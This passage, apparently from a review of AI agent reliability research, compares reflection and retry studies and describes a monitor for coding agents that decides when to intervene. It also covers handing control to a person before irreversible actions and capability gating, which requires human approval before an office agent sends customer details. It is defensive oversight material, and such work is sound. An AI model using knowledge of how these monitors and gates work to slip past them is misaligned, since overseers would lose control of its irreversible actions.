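The same formula may explain why reflection did better in the study by Zhang, Choubey and colleagues. It turned 39% of failures into successes and 6% of successes into failures, so it would help whenever more than about 13% of runs fail without it. Their agent could compare alternatives that addressed a specific doubt, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' agents received only a general warning or a forced retry. The studies also used different underlying models, so it is unclear which difference caused the better result.

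*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor for coding agents to take into account that an agent may recover without help. The monitor leaves an imperfect action alone unless there is good reason to expect stepping in to help the agent finish the task.

Lin and colleagues note that waiting before a handover can provide more evidence, but that a handover is most valuable before an irreversible action. They also describe capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible actions in advance. For example, the office agent could search records and draft an email freely, but would need a person's approval to send customer details, however confident it was.
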